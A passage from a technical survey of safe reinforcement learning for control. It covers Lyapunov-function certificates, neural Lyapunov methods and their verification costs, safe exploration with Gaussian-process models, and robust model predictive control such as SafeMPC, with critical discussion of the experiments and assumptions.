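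The future cost that Berkenkamp and colleagues use is discounted and only approximate, but this does not endanger the machine because they still test for the decrease on the grid. A bad candidate leads to a smaller certified region, not a false certificate. The shape of the level sets also limits the certified region. If the true region of attraction is long and bent while the level sets of $v$ are ellipses, the largest ellipse that fits will leave many safe states uncertified, and the learner cannot visit them however much data it has.

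### Neural Lyapunov functions

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, addressed this mismatch by training a neural network to match the shape of the safe region. Their candidate is $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x)$, the squared length of the output of a network $\phi$. They constructed each layer to output zero only for a zero input, so $v$ is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere whatever the network's weights. The only condition left to check is that $v$ decreases.

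Training starts from a level set that has already passed the grid test. The algorithm samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates each one forward. It labels a state "safe" if it ends up inside the certified set, since every trajectory that enters the set converges, and "unsafe" otherwise. The network then learns to separate the two groups, with a penalty wherever $v$ fails to decrease at a safe state. After each round, the algorithm uses the grid test to find the largest level set it can certify with the new network.

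On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction after 18 rounds, more than either of two standard candidates did. One was the quadratic function from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for a linearised system. The other was a sixth-degree polynomial found by *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which was at a disadvantage because the method cannot represent the torque limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the certified set grows in every round, and it sometimes shrank because the decrease condition failed near the goal. Their simulations used the true dynamics. For an unknown system, they suggest using a GP's prediction instead. The labels could then be wrong, but the grid test, with its error bounds, would still protect the machine.

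Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train the controller together with $v$ and replace the grid with a search for counterexamples. They work in continuous time, where $v$ must have a negative time derivative along the system's trajectories. A *learner* adjusts both functions to reduce the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions over a sample of states. A *falsifier* then searches the whole domain for states that violate the conditions. It adds any violating state it finds to the training sample, and the learner runs again. The procedure ends with a certificate when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

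The falsifier is dReal, a program that decides whether a formula over the real numbers has a solution. It never misses a real violation, but it may report false ones, which are harmless because they only add training samples. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the goal, where rounding errors would make the test unreliable. Their search takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all instances efficiently.

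Later work simplifies either the search or the candidate. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) finds counterexamples during training by following the gradient towards larger violations. This takes less computation, but finding no violation this way does not prove that none exists. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a quadratic term to the network to give it more structure. *PolarNet* (2026) uses a network whose gradient is zero at only one point. This removes a common cause of failure, because in continuous time $v$ cannot be decreasing at a state where its gradient is zero. *Hyperlyve* (Paré, 2026) restricts the candidate to networks with one hidden layer of piecewise linear units, which divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries. Its verifier uses these regions to determine whether the candidate is a Lyapunov function.

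### How many states can be verified

The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of state variables. If each variable is scaled to run from −1 to 1, each side of a cell can be at most $2\tau/n$ long, because the distance is the sum of the differences in all $n$ coordinates. The grid therefore needs $(n/\tau)^n$ points. With $\tau = 0.05$, this is 1,600 points for two variables and about 41 million for four. At a million tests per second, testing the whole grid takes 41 seconds for four variables, 35 days for six, and more than 13,000 years for eight.

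Berkenkamp and colleagues noted that larger systems would need a grid that adapts to the problem. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use such a scheme, *branch and bound*, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. It starts with one box around the whole region and computes the worst value the decrease condition could take in the box. If that value is acceptable, the box needs no more checking. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box and repeats the test on each half, so small boxes appear only where the condition is close to failing.

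The bounds are tight because the network's design limits how sharply $v$ can curve. If an algorithm uses only a bound on the slope of the function it checks, the worst-case number of boxes grows like $(1/\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the precision of the check. With a bound on the curvature, it grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{n/2}$, which is far fewer boxes but still increases exponentially with $n$. The table gives the average times that Wei and colleagues measured for checking the decrease condition with a two-layer network for $v$, alongside the size of a uniform grid with $\tau = 0.05$.

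| System | State variables | Uniform grid points | dReal | Branch and bound on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,600 | about 16 minutes, or over 1 hour | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 41 million | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 3 trillion | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm (SCARA) | 8 | 430 quadrillion | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

Some of the gain over dReal comes from hardware, since dReal runs only on CPUs. But the new method still checked the pendulum in 0.8 seconds on a CPU. Wei and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN, a GPU program that bounds a neural network's output over a box of inputs. It verified the pendulum in 4.4 seconds but returned no valid result for the decrease condition on the larger systems. Other groups have had more success with it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025)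 extended the program to continuous-time systems and reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal.

For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues certified 72% of the state space they considered, against 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for LQR. Their motor can supply 15 newton-metres and gravity exerts at most 9.8, so the motor can hold the pendulum at any angle. A motor too weak to do this would leave much less to certify. From 200 starting points on the boundary of the certified region, their controller settled in 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 for Chang's method and 11.4 for LQR, and it used the least control effort of the three. They leave out a ball of radius 0.3 around the goal and prove that the system ends up near the goal and stays there. They do not claim that it converges to the goal itself, because they allow for a disturbance that never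 stops.

One can also certify more states by relaxing the requirement that $v$ fall at every step. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) tests a weighted combination of its values over several future steps, so $v$ may rise briefly. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, looking further ahead increased the certified volume from 103 to 114, about 10%, but verification took longer.

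Results for more than eight variables exist, but they prove something different. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained and verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes. Their certificate shows *contraction*, which means that neighbouring trajectories approach one another. *SCORE* (2026) reaches 500 variables by sampling for the worst violations and estimating statistically how bad an unseen one could be. This is not a formal proof, and the 500-variable test system was linear, so solving a matrix equation would already give a Lyapunov function. In the same comparison, neural candidates checked by solvers such as dReal handled at most two variables within ten minutes. Random noise makes certification harder, because $v$ can then rise by chance and the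 certificate can guarantee convergence only with some probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) obtains such certificates with dReal and describes high-dimensional systems as inherently difficult even with neural networks.

Most of these results assume known equations of motion, which a learner doesn't have. Wei and colleagues explain that their method can still be applied by treating the model's error as a disturbance no larger than a known error bound at each state, such as one from a GP, and verifying the decrease for every disturbance within that bound. The certificate then holds with the same probability as the bound. They did not run this experiment, so it is unknown how much of the 72% would remain under realistic error bounds. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition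 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does use learned dynamics, a small network trained to imitate a planar quadrotor. A proof for that network applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the quadrotor.

A learner also has to repeat the verification whenever it changes its policy, which would take about nine and a half hours each time for the robot arm. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the machine can keep running during verification, because the last certified policy remains safe to use for as long as necessary.

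## Improving a policy inside the certified region

A policy with a certified region of attraction is safe there, but it may still be slow or wasteful. A learner has to improve the policy without losing the certificate. The simplest way is to restrict the learner to actions that lower the Lyapunov function.

### Choosing among controllers that all lower v

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to a simulated pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down, and has to swing up and balance. The pendulum's mass, its length and gravity are all set to 1, and the motor's torque is limited to 0.225. Holding the pendulum horizontal would take a torque of 1, so the motor has to swing it back and forth to build up energy.

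The energy is $E = 1 + \cos\psi + \tfrac12\dot\psi^2$, which is 0 at the start and 2 when the pendulum stands upright and still. From any state with $E = 2$, the pendulum swings up and approaches the upright position with the motor off. Perkins and Barto therefore use $v = 2 - E$, which is zero at all of these states, not only at the goal. The energy changes at the rate $\dot\psi u$, so a torque $u$ in the direction of motion lowers $v$.

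The learning program, or agent, chooses between two controllers. Both push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half, and both reduce the torque where it would only balance gravity. Each choice lasts one second. Perkins and Barto prove that every second adds at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ of energy, wherever the pendulum is, unless it reaches the target energy first. The pendulum therefore reaches the target energy within $2/\Delta$ seconds, rounded up, whichever controllers the agent picks. Because this holds even for random choices, the agent can safely use any learning algorithm to shorten the swing-up.

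They repeated the experiment with a simulated three-joint robot arm, where the cost penalises torque and distance from the target position. The table compares the constrained agents with agents that had more freedom. Every agent chose actions at random 10% of the time during learning, but not during tests.

| Agent | Early tests | Late tests | Late learning trials | Worst single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
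| Pendulum, must lower $v$ | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 21.2 s | 35.2 s |
| Pendulum, may also apply a constant torque | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | 21.0 s | over 900 s |
| Pendulum, no energy-based controllers | 584 s | 18.7 s | 22.3 s | over 900 s |
| Arm, must lower $v$ | cost 445 | cost 320 | cost 353 | cost 2,412 |
| Arm, need not lower $v$ | cost 2,219 | cost 284 | cost 442 | cost 244,510 |

The constraint made the final pendulum policy about 6% slower than the policy of the agent that could also apply a constant torque, and the final arm policy about 13% worse. Perkins and Barto attribute the pendulum's delay to its reversals, when its speed passes through zero and it gains almost no energy. Pushing briefly against the motion would be faster overall, because the pendulum would reverse sooner and spend more time at high speed, but the constraint forbids this because the pendulum loses energy at first.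 The fastest agent, at 18.7 seconds, also benefited from being able to keep using the motor after the pendulum had enough energy.

The results were different in the trials where the agents were still exploring. The constrained pendulum agent was about as fast as the others, and the constrained arm agent's cost was 20% lower than the free one's, because a random choice among good controllers does little harm. A machine that must work while it learns may therefore perform no worse with the constraint.

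All of this requires known dynamics. Perkins and Barto conceded that the agent could then learn in simulation, where safety is no concern. They conjectured that the approach would extend to uncertain systems if a single function were a Lyapunov function for every system in a class.

### The learning loop for unknown dynamics

Berkenkamp and colleagues drop both the known dynamics and the fixed menu of controllers. Their practical algorithm starts with a safe policy and a GP model, and repeats five steps:

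1. It updates the policy, a neural network, by gradient descent on an objective that combines cost and safety.
2. It recomputes the certified level set. With the new policy held fixed, it finds the largest height $c$ for which every grid point in $\mathcal{V}(c)$ passes the decrease test.
3. It finds the state-action pairs that lead back into this set, meaning that the upper bound on the next value of $v$ is at most $c$.
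4. Among these pairs it picks the one whose next value is most uncertain, drives the system to that state and applies the action.
5. It adds the measured next state to the GP's data.

The condition in step 3 is weaker than the one the policy has to meet. An exploratory action may raise $v$ as long as the next state is still in the level set, because the certified policy can take over from there. The same policy serves as the backup controller on the way to a measurement, whenever the planned action might take the system out of the set.

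The one-dimensional example from the discussion of certificates shows how much freedom this gives. The model predicted a next state of $1.2x + u$, the policy was $u = -0.7x$, and the certified set was $|x| \le 2.15$. At $x = 1$ the error bound is 0.2, and we now assume it holds for every action. A policy passes the decrease test at this state only if its action is between about −1.85 and −0.55, but every action between about −3.1 and 0.7 keeps the next state inside the certified set. So the learner can try a push away from the goal that no certified policy would apply at this state, and use the result to improve the model.

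Measuring the most uncertain state-action pair can waste data. The model's uncertainty is usually highest for extreme actions, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that measurements far from the current policy's actions are unlikely to enlarge the certified set. Gradient descent changes the policy only a little at a time, so they restrict exploration to actions within a fixed distance of the policy's own. Random sampling within the level set is enough to find suitable pairs, so they don't compute the whole set of safe pairs.

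### Theorem 4 and the oracle

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that an idealised version of the loop does not stop expanding its certified region long before it has to. In step 1 this version finds the policy with the largest certifiable level set, and it uses Lipschitz constants to extend safety from known pairs to their neighbours.

The theorem compares this learner with an *oracle*, an imaginary competitor that starts from the same safe pairs. At any pair in its safe set, the oracle can learn the next value of $v$ to within $\epsilon$. It also knows the Lipschitz constants and always finds the best policy for enlarging the set. It then adds the pairs it can now show to be safe, and continues until the set stops growing. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the idealised learner has all of these properties together:

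- The certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No measurement takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number $n^*$ of measurements, the learner has found every safe pair that the oracle finds with accuracy $\epsilon$. It never accepts a pair that an oracle with perfect accuracy would leave out.

The oracle, like the learner, must stay inside its safe set. If the pendulum could also recover from some states beyond a band that cannot be certified, neither the oracle nor the learner would find them.

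The proof works by counting. As long as the safe set does not grow, measuring the most uncertain pair again and again narrows the widest interval, which eventually becomes narrower than $\epsilon$. At that point the learner knows as much as the oracle does, so either it can add at least one new pair or the oracle could not add one either. The grid contains finitely many pairs, so the set can grow only finitely often. This gives the condition

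$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,q\,L_v^2\,(|\bar R|+1)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables, $|\bar R|$ is the number of grid pairs that can ever become safe, and $C = 8/\ln(1 + 1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$. (The theorem prints $L_v^2$ in the denominator, but the steps of the proof put it in the numerator.)

The number $n^*$ is finite but very large. For example, suppose there are two state variables, noise of 0.1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L_v = 1$, with 1,600 grid states and 10 actions that can all become safe. With $\beta = 3.9$ and $\gamma_n = 50$, as in the earlier numerical example, the condition requires more than four billion measurements, and $\gamma_n would be larger by then. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 50 measurements in their experiment. The theorem guarantees that the learner does not get stuck, but it is of little use for predicting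 how long learning takes in practice.

Its assumptions are also demanding. The user must supply a Lyapunov function, which stays fixed, and the largest region the learner can find is the largest level set of that function. The RKHS norm of the error $g$ must have a known bound, and states and actions must come from a finite grid.

The most doubtful assumption for a physical machine is that the learner can take a measurement at any safe state-action pair it chooses. A pendulum cannot jump to an arbitrary angle and velocity. If it leans 10 degrees to the left and is swinging back fast, it must have leaned further left a moment earlier, and that earlier state may lie outside the certified set. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice.

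### Region size and task cost

The ideal update in Theorem 4 ignores performance, so it can choose a policy that increases the cost. In the one-dimensional example, the policy proportional to $x$ with the largest certified region is $u = -1.2x$, which aims to reach the goal in one step. It raises the limit of the region from 2.15 to about 4.8. But if the cost of each step is $x^2 + u^2$ and the model's prediction is exact, its total cost from $x = 1$ is 2.44, compared with 1.99 for the original policy and 1.95 for the best one. A policy that acts this strongly only near the edge of the region could certify nearly as many states at a lower cost. The ideal update would not select that policy even if its region were only one grid point smaller.

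The ideal update is also intractable in general. The practical version replaces it with a policy that minimises, summed over the grid states,

$$\ell(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma\, J\big(\mu(x,\pi(x))\big) + \lambda\,\big(u(x) - v(x) + L\tau\big).$$

The first two terms are the cost of the current step and the discounted future cost from the predicted next state. In the bracket, $u(x)$ is the upper bound on the next value of $v$. The bracket is negative exactly where the state passes the decrease test. It grows with the model's uncertainty, so the update favours actions whose outcomes the learner can predict well. It also grows with the policy's Lipschitz constant, which discourages policies whose actions change sharply between nearby states.

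Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and use the future cost $J$ as the Lyapunov function $v$. As written, this objective does not exactly minimize cost, even with a perfect model. The bracket adds the next state's future cost a second time, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ its weight is 1.9 instead of 0.9. The bracket also keeps rewarding a faster decrease in $v$ at states that already pass the test. Both effects favour policies that use more torque to reach the goal sooner.

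The safety guarantee still holds after the change because it does not depend on how the policy was chosen. Minimising the sum may produce a policy that fails the test at some states, but step 2 then certifies a smaller level set, and the learner collects data only inside it. If the set shrinks too much, the learner can return to the previous policy, whose certificate is still valid.

The exploration guarantee no longer holds, because its proof assumes that every round uses the policy with the largest region, and gradient descent may converge to a different policy. The proof also assumes that $v$ is fixed, but recomputing $J$ for each improved policy would change $v$.

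### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on their simulated pendulum with the weak motor. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The initial policy was optimal for the prior model, whose mass was too low, so it pushed the true pendulum too weakly and stabilized it only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. The learned policy brought the pendulum upright at a much lower control cost than the initial one, though they show this only in a plot, without a number. They fixed $\beta$ at 2, so the joint guarantee did not apply.

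The experiment compares the learned policy only with the initial policy, which is a weak baseline because any method that corrected the mass would probably have beaten it. Computing the best policy for the true dynamics, which is possible in simulation, would have shown how much performance was still missing. A learner without the decrease test, given the same 50 measurements, would have shown how much of that loss was due to safety. The experiment also doesn't test identifying the system first and optimising afterwards. It shows that a policy can improve a great deal without leaving the certified region, but not whether the method gives up 1% or 50% of the achievable performance.

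### Lyapunov functions in deep reinforcement learning

Later methods scale to larger systems by giving up the certified grid. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to predict their long-term reward. They add a third network that predicts the future safety cost, and use this prediction as the Lyapunov candidate. A GP estimates how much the prediction changes from one step to the next, without a learned model of the dynamics. The policy is trained to maximise the predicted reward, with a large penalty wherever the GP's error bounds allow the safety cost to rise. A further term rewards actions close to the edge of what the bounds allow, which is meant to reduce the GP's uncertainty.

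Fan and Li tried this on two simulated systems. In a pendulum swing-up task, a catastrophe meant passing through the lowest position. Their agent had none during training and matched plain DDPG's final performance after about 40,000 steps, while DDPG needed 500,000. The other system was the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot with 17 state variables, where a catastrophe meant a fall. The agent fell less often than DDPG during training and reached a comparable return after about 50,000 steps instead of 700,000. When Fan and Li stopped updating the GP, rewards dropped and falls increased as training went on.

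These performance comparisons are stronger than the one for the 2017 algorithm, but the safety evidence is weaker. Fan and Li refer to provable stability certificates, but their method only discourages unsafe actions with a penalty and doesn't check a region before the robot acts. In addition, the GP's data are differences between a network's predictions, and the bounds hold only if the errors in these differences behave like bounded noise.

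The half-cheetah agent also started with a demonstration. Fan and Li tried two, and the better one had a return of 4,985, slightly more than the 4,977 that DDPG reached after 700,000 steps. Plain DDPG received the same initial data, so the comparison is fair, but the agent did not learn to run fast from scratch. Training was also safe with the poorer demonstration, which had a return of 2,438, although the results varied more between runs.

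A Lyapunov condition can also improve performance directly. Zhang (2024), in *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions*, a course project, modifies SAVED, a method that plans with a learned model and estimates the cost beyond the planning horizon with a neural network. In a simulated task with no obstacles at all, SAVED often failed to bring a point mass to its goal, because the estimated cost had local minima in which the planner got stuck. Zhang trained the network to decrease along trajectories and gave it the form

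$$V(x) = x^\top\big(l I + N(x)^\top N(x)\big)x,$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output matrix and $l$ a positive constant. This function is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere by construction.

Zhang reports lower costs, more completed runs and fewer constraint violations than with SAVED in four navigation tasks, each with four state variables. The evidence is weak because Zhang gives the results only in plots, without numerical values. The chosen form also suits these tasks well, since it grows with the distance from the goal. The stability result behind the method assumes a suitable Lyapunov function and a bound on the model's error, but training on samples encourages the function to decrease and doesn't guarantee it.

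Kushwaha and Biron's 2025 review describes several other methods that use the Lyapunov conditions as a training signal. One learns a Lyapunov function together with the policy and penalises violations at sampled states. It needs no model, because it estimates the rate of change of $v$ from the difference between successive states. Kushwaha and Biron call the resulting assurances empirical or probabilistic, and warn that the learned function may be valid only for states like those in the training data. In another method, Westenbroek and colleagues derive a Lyapunov function from an inaccurate model and include it in the value that the agent learns. The agent can then find a stabilising controller with a smaller discount factor, which means looking less far ahead. Westenbroek's team tested the method on a four-legged robot and a cart with a pole.

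Kushwaha and Biron criticise the 2017 algorithm for needing a safe initial policy and for its conservatism, which they attribute to the Lipschitz bounds, the grid and the model's error bounds. They list identifying which of these is responsible in a given case as an open problem. The pendulum experiment could not show this because it varied none of them.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term Lyapunov function differently. They limit the expected total of a safety cost. Their Lyapunov function $v(x)$ must be at least the current step's safety cost plus the expected value of $v$ at the next state, which makes it an upper limit on the expected safety cost still to come. If $v$ is within the allowed total at the start, the expected total is too. A later version for continuous actions meets this condition by adjusting either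 the policy's parameters or each proposed action. They tested it on simulated robots and on a real robot navigating indoors. These methods need no model of the dynamics, but their guarantee covers only the expected total cost.

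## Planning with a guaranteed way back to safety

A Lyapunov certificate covers a whole region of states, and the learner has to renew it whenever the policy changes. MPC checks only one plan, which starts from the machine's current state, but it has to make and check a new one at every step, before the next action is due.

### The planning problem

Suppose for now that the engineer knows the dynamics $f$. From a state $x$, MPC chooses $N$ actions that solve

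$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x,\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathcal{X},\quad u_i \in \mathcal{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the allowed states and actions. The *terminal cost* $V_f$ accounts for everything that happens after the plan ends. The last condition is the terminal constraint.

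Because a learned model can't predict the next state exactly, the planner predicts sets of states $\mathcal{R}_0, \dots, \mathcal{R}_N$. The first contains only the current state. Each later set must contain every state that the system could reach in one step from the set before it, under any dynamics within the error bounds. A plan is valid only if each $\mathcal{R}_i$ lies inside $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{R}_N$ lies inside $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$. If the predicted sets are too large, the planner may find no valid plan even where a safe one exists.

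### Why the planned cost is a Lyapunov function

Let $V(x)$ be the cost of the best plan from $x$. With known dynamics, $V$ is a Lyapunov function for the MPC controller if two conditions hold. The backup controller $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ must keep the system in the safe set using only allowed actions. And under the backup controller, the terminal cost must fall at every step by at least the cost of that step:

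$$V_f\big(f(x,\pi_{\text{safe}}(x))\big) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) call such conditions standard and note that a local Lyapunov function can provide the safe set. The backup controller's undiscounted future cost meets the second condition exactly.

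For the proof, take the best plan from $x$, with actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and final state $x_N$. The controller applies $u_0$ and the system arrives at $x_1$. From there it could follow the rest of the old plan and then take one step with the backup controller. This shifted plan is valid, because its states up to $x_N$ met the constraints before and the backup controller keeps the added state in the safe set. Compared with the old plan, it saves the cost $\ell(x,u_0)$. It adds the cost of the backup step and the change in the terminal cost, which by the inequality sum to at most zero. The best plan from $x_1$ costs no more than the shifted one, so

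$$V(x_1) \le V(x) - \ell(x,u_0).$$

The planned cost therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the goal, where it is zero. Summing the inequality over a whole run shows that the costs the system incurs total at most $V(x_0)$. The total can stay bounded only if the cost per step shrinks to zero, so the system converges to the goal, as long as states far from the goal always have a substantial cost. Every state from which a valid plan exists therefore belongs to the region of attraction. The engineer has to certify only the safe set, and the planner extends the region to all states that can reach this set within $N$ steps.

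The bound on the total cost is also a performance guarantee. In the one-dimensional example from earlier sections, the model predicts a next state of $1.2x + u$, a step costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the policy $u = -0.7x$ has a total cost of 1.99 from $x = 1$. Suppose the model is exact and MPC uses this policy as the backup controller and the policy's future cost as the terminal cost. When MPC plans one step ahead, its first plan has a cost of 1.96. Because the controller replans at every step, the actual total is 1.95, which equals the best achievable cost to two decimals.

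This proof holds only if the system arrives exactly at $x_1$. With a learned model, it arrives somewhere in $\mathcal{R}_1$, and following the shifted plan from there may violate a constraint.

### One model for safety and another for performance

In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) solved this problem by giving the planner two models. They assume that the true dynamics are a known linear model plus an unknown error that stays within a known bounded set. The planner applies the same actions to both models. It checks the constraints using the linear model, with a *tube* around the predicted trajectory wide enough to contain the true one for any error in that set. It computes the cost using the linear model plus a statistical estimate of the error, which improves as data arrive.

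A bad estimate can make the machine slow or wasteful but can't make it break a constraint. The proof again shifts the old plan. The tube widens along the plan just enough to absorb the deviation that one step of error can cause, so the shifted plan is valid wherever in the tube the system has landed. The guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$ because the error bound is assumed to hold with certainty. Aswani and colleagues call the controller stable whatever the cost function, but their argument relies on the allowed sets being bounded, so it shows that the state stays bounded, not that it converges to a goal. On performance, they show that if the system's motion is varied enough, the controller's actions converge in probability to those of an MPC controller that knows the true dynamics.

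However, the data never relax the constraints. Aswani and colleagues chose this deliberately because a learned model can be wrong. They add that a tube around the learned model would have to be even wider if it allowed for the worst possible estimate as well as the worst possible error. The controller therefore gets better at choosing among the plans the original error bound permits, but the range of permitted plans never grows.

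### How uncertainty accumulates over a plan

The one-dimensional example shows why tubes need feedback. Let the true next state differ from $1.2x + u$ by at most 0.1, and let the safe set be $|x| \le 1$. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, the predicted set is an interval whose half-width $r$ starts at zero and grows by the rule

$$r \;\to\; 1.2\,r + 0.1.$$

The half-widths are 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74, 0.99 and 1.29. A six-step plan can satisfy the terminal constraint only if its last interval is centred almost exactly on zero. At seven steps the interval is wider than the safe set, so no list of actions gives a valid plan.

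This prediction ignores the fact that the controller will observe the state at each step and can correct deviations. Suppose the plan instead specifies the actions $u_i = k_i - 0.7(x_i - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the centre of the predicted interval and the planner chooses only the numbers $k_i$. A deviation from the centre then shrinks by half at each step before the new error is added:

$$r \;\to\; 0.5\,r + 0.1.$$

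The half-width now never exceeds 0.2, however long the plan is. The correction can change the action by up to $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ in either direction, so the planner has to reserve that much of the motor's range at each end.

### SafeMPC

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeMPC, which uses a GP's error bounds in its constraints. The predicted sets can shrink as the model improves, so plans that were too uncertain at first can become valid. The 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues extends the method to reinforcement learning tasks.

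In several dimensions, the exact set of possible next states has a complicated shape. SafeMPC encloses it in an ellipsoid, computed from the ellipsoid of the step before. Let $\bar z$ be the centre of the current ellipsoid together with its planned action. The method linearises the prior model $h$ around $\bar z$ and adds the GP's prediction of the error at that point. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so this part is exact. What it leaves out is, in each coordinate, at most

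$$d = \beta\,\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, l^2 + L_g\, l,$$

where $l$ is the greatest distance from $\bar z$ to any state and action that the ellipsoid and the feedback allow. The first term is the GP's error bound at the centre. The second bounds the curvature that linearising $h$ ignores, using the Lipschitz constant $L_{\nabla h}$ of its gradient. The third allows for the unknown error $g$ to differ between the centre and the rest of the ellipsoid.

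These bounds form a box, which SafeMPC encloses in a second ellipsoid. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses the sum in a third one, which is the predicted set for the next step. Repeating this $N$ times gives the sets for the whole plan. Ellipsoids are convenient because each linear constraint, such as a maximum angle, becomes a single inequality in the ellipsoid's centre and shape. Koller and colleagues use the same kind of feedback as in the one-dimensional example, but they fix its strength in advance because optimising it proved numerically difficult.

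At every step, SafeMPC tries to find a new plan whose ellipsoids satisfy all the constraints. If it finds one, it applies the first action. If it doesn't, it applies the next action of the last valid plan, and when that plan runs out it uses the backup controller. Safety is unaffected whether the solver fails because no valid plan exists or because it got stuck in a hard optimisation problem.

Koller and colleagues prove by induction that at every time the controller has a way to keep the system within its constraints forever. This holds at the start because the system begins in the safe set, where the backup controller is safe. Suppose it holds at time $t$. If the solver finds a new plan at time $t+1$, the system stays within that plan's ellipsoids, enters the safe set, and can continue with the backup controller. If the solver finds none, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe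 set, and the backup controller is safe from there. The old plan doesn't need to be checked again when the model changes, because its ellipsoids already contained the true trajectory. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run, provided the error bounds hold jointly for all plans and times.

This theorem guarantees constraint satisfaction but not convergence to the goal. The proof allows any objective and places no condition on a terminal cost. A controller that never finds a plan and runs the backup controller forever would satisfy the theorem. SafeMPC also lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that a valid plan at one step guarantees another at the next. The 2018 version required the backup controller to keep the system inside the safe set. The 2019 version requires only that the backup controller keep the system within its constraints after it enters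 the safe set. This makes a suitable safe set easier to find, but the system may leave the set, possibly to a state from which the solver finds no new plan.

The pendulum simulation in the 2019 paper shows that safety can depend heavily on the choice of safe set. Koller and colleagues placed no constraints on the angle or velocity, so the theorem alone did not rule out a fall. The terminal constraint kept the pendulum up because they chose a safe set inside the backup controller's true region of attraction. They computed this controller from the true dynamics, which a learner on a real machine would not know.

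### Why the predicted sets grow too large

SafeMPC's ellipsoids are larger than they need to be, partly because of the repeated enclosures. In two dimensions, the smallest ellipse around a rectangle has an area 57% larger than the rectangle, and the method adds such an excess at every step. Using Lipschitz constants also enlarges the ellipsoids, because it treats the dynamics as if they changed everywhere as fast as they do at the worst point. When Koller and colleagues explored with the pendulum, planning four steps ahead worked better than planning five, which was already too cautious.

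Another cause is that SafeMPC treats the error at each step as a new worst case, although the dynamics are a single fixed function. Suppose a cart starts at 0 and moves by $\theta u$ when the controller applies $u$, where the unknown factor $\theta$ is fixed and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the controller applies $+1$ and then $-1$, the cart returns exactly to 0. A step-by-step calculation puts the cart between 0.9 and 1.1 after the first action. It then allows $\theta$ to take a different value for the second action, so it puts the final position between −0.2 and 0.2.

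### Planning with sampled dynamics

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by drawing complete dynamics functions from the GP. The planner looks for a single list of actions that meets the constraints when simulated under every sampled function. In the cart example, each sample would have its own fixed $\theta$, and every simulated cart would return to the start.

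A computer can't store a random function's values at infinitely many inputs, so the method draws values only where the solver evaluates the function. It treats each drawn value as another data point for that sample, which keeps later values consistent with earlier ones, as if the whole function had been drawn at the start.

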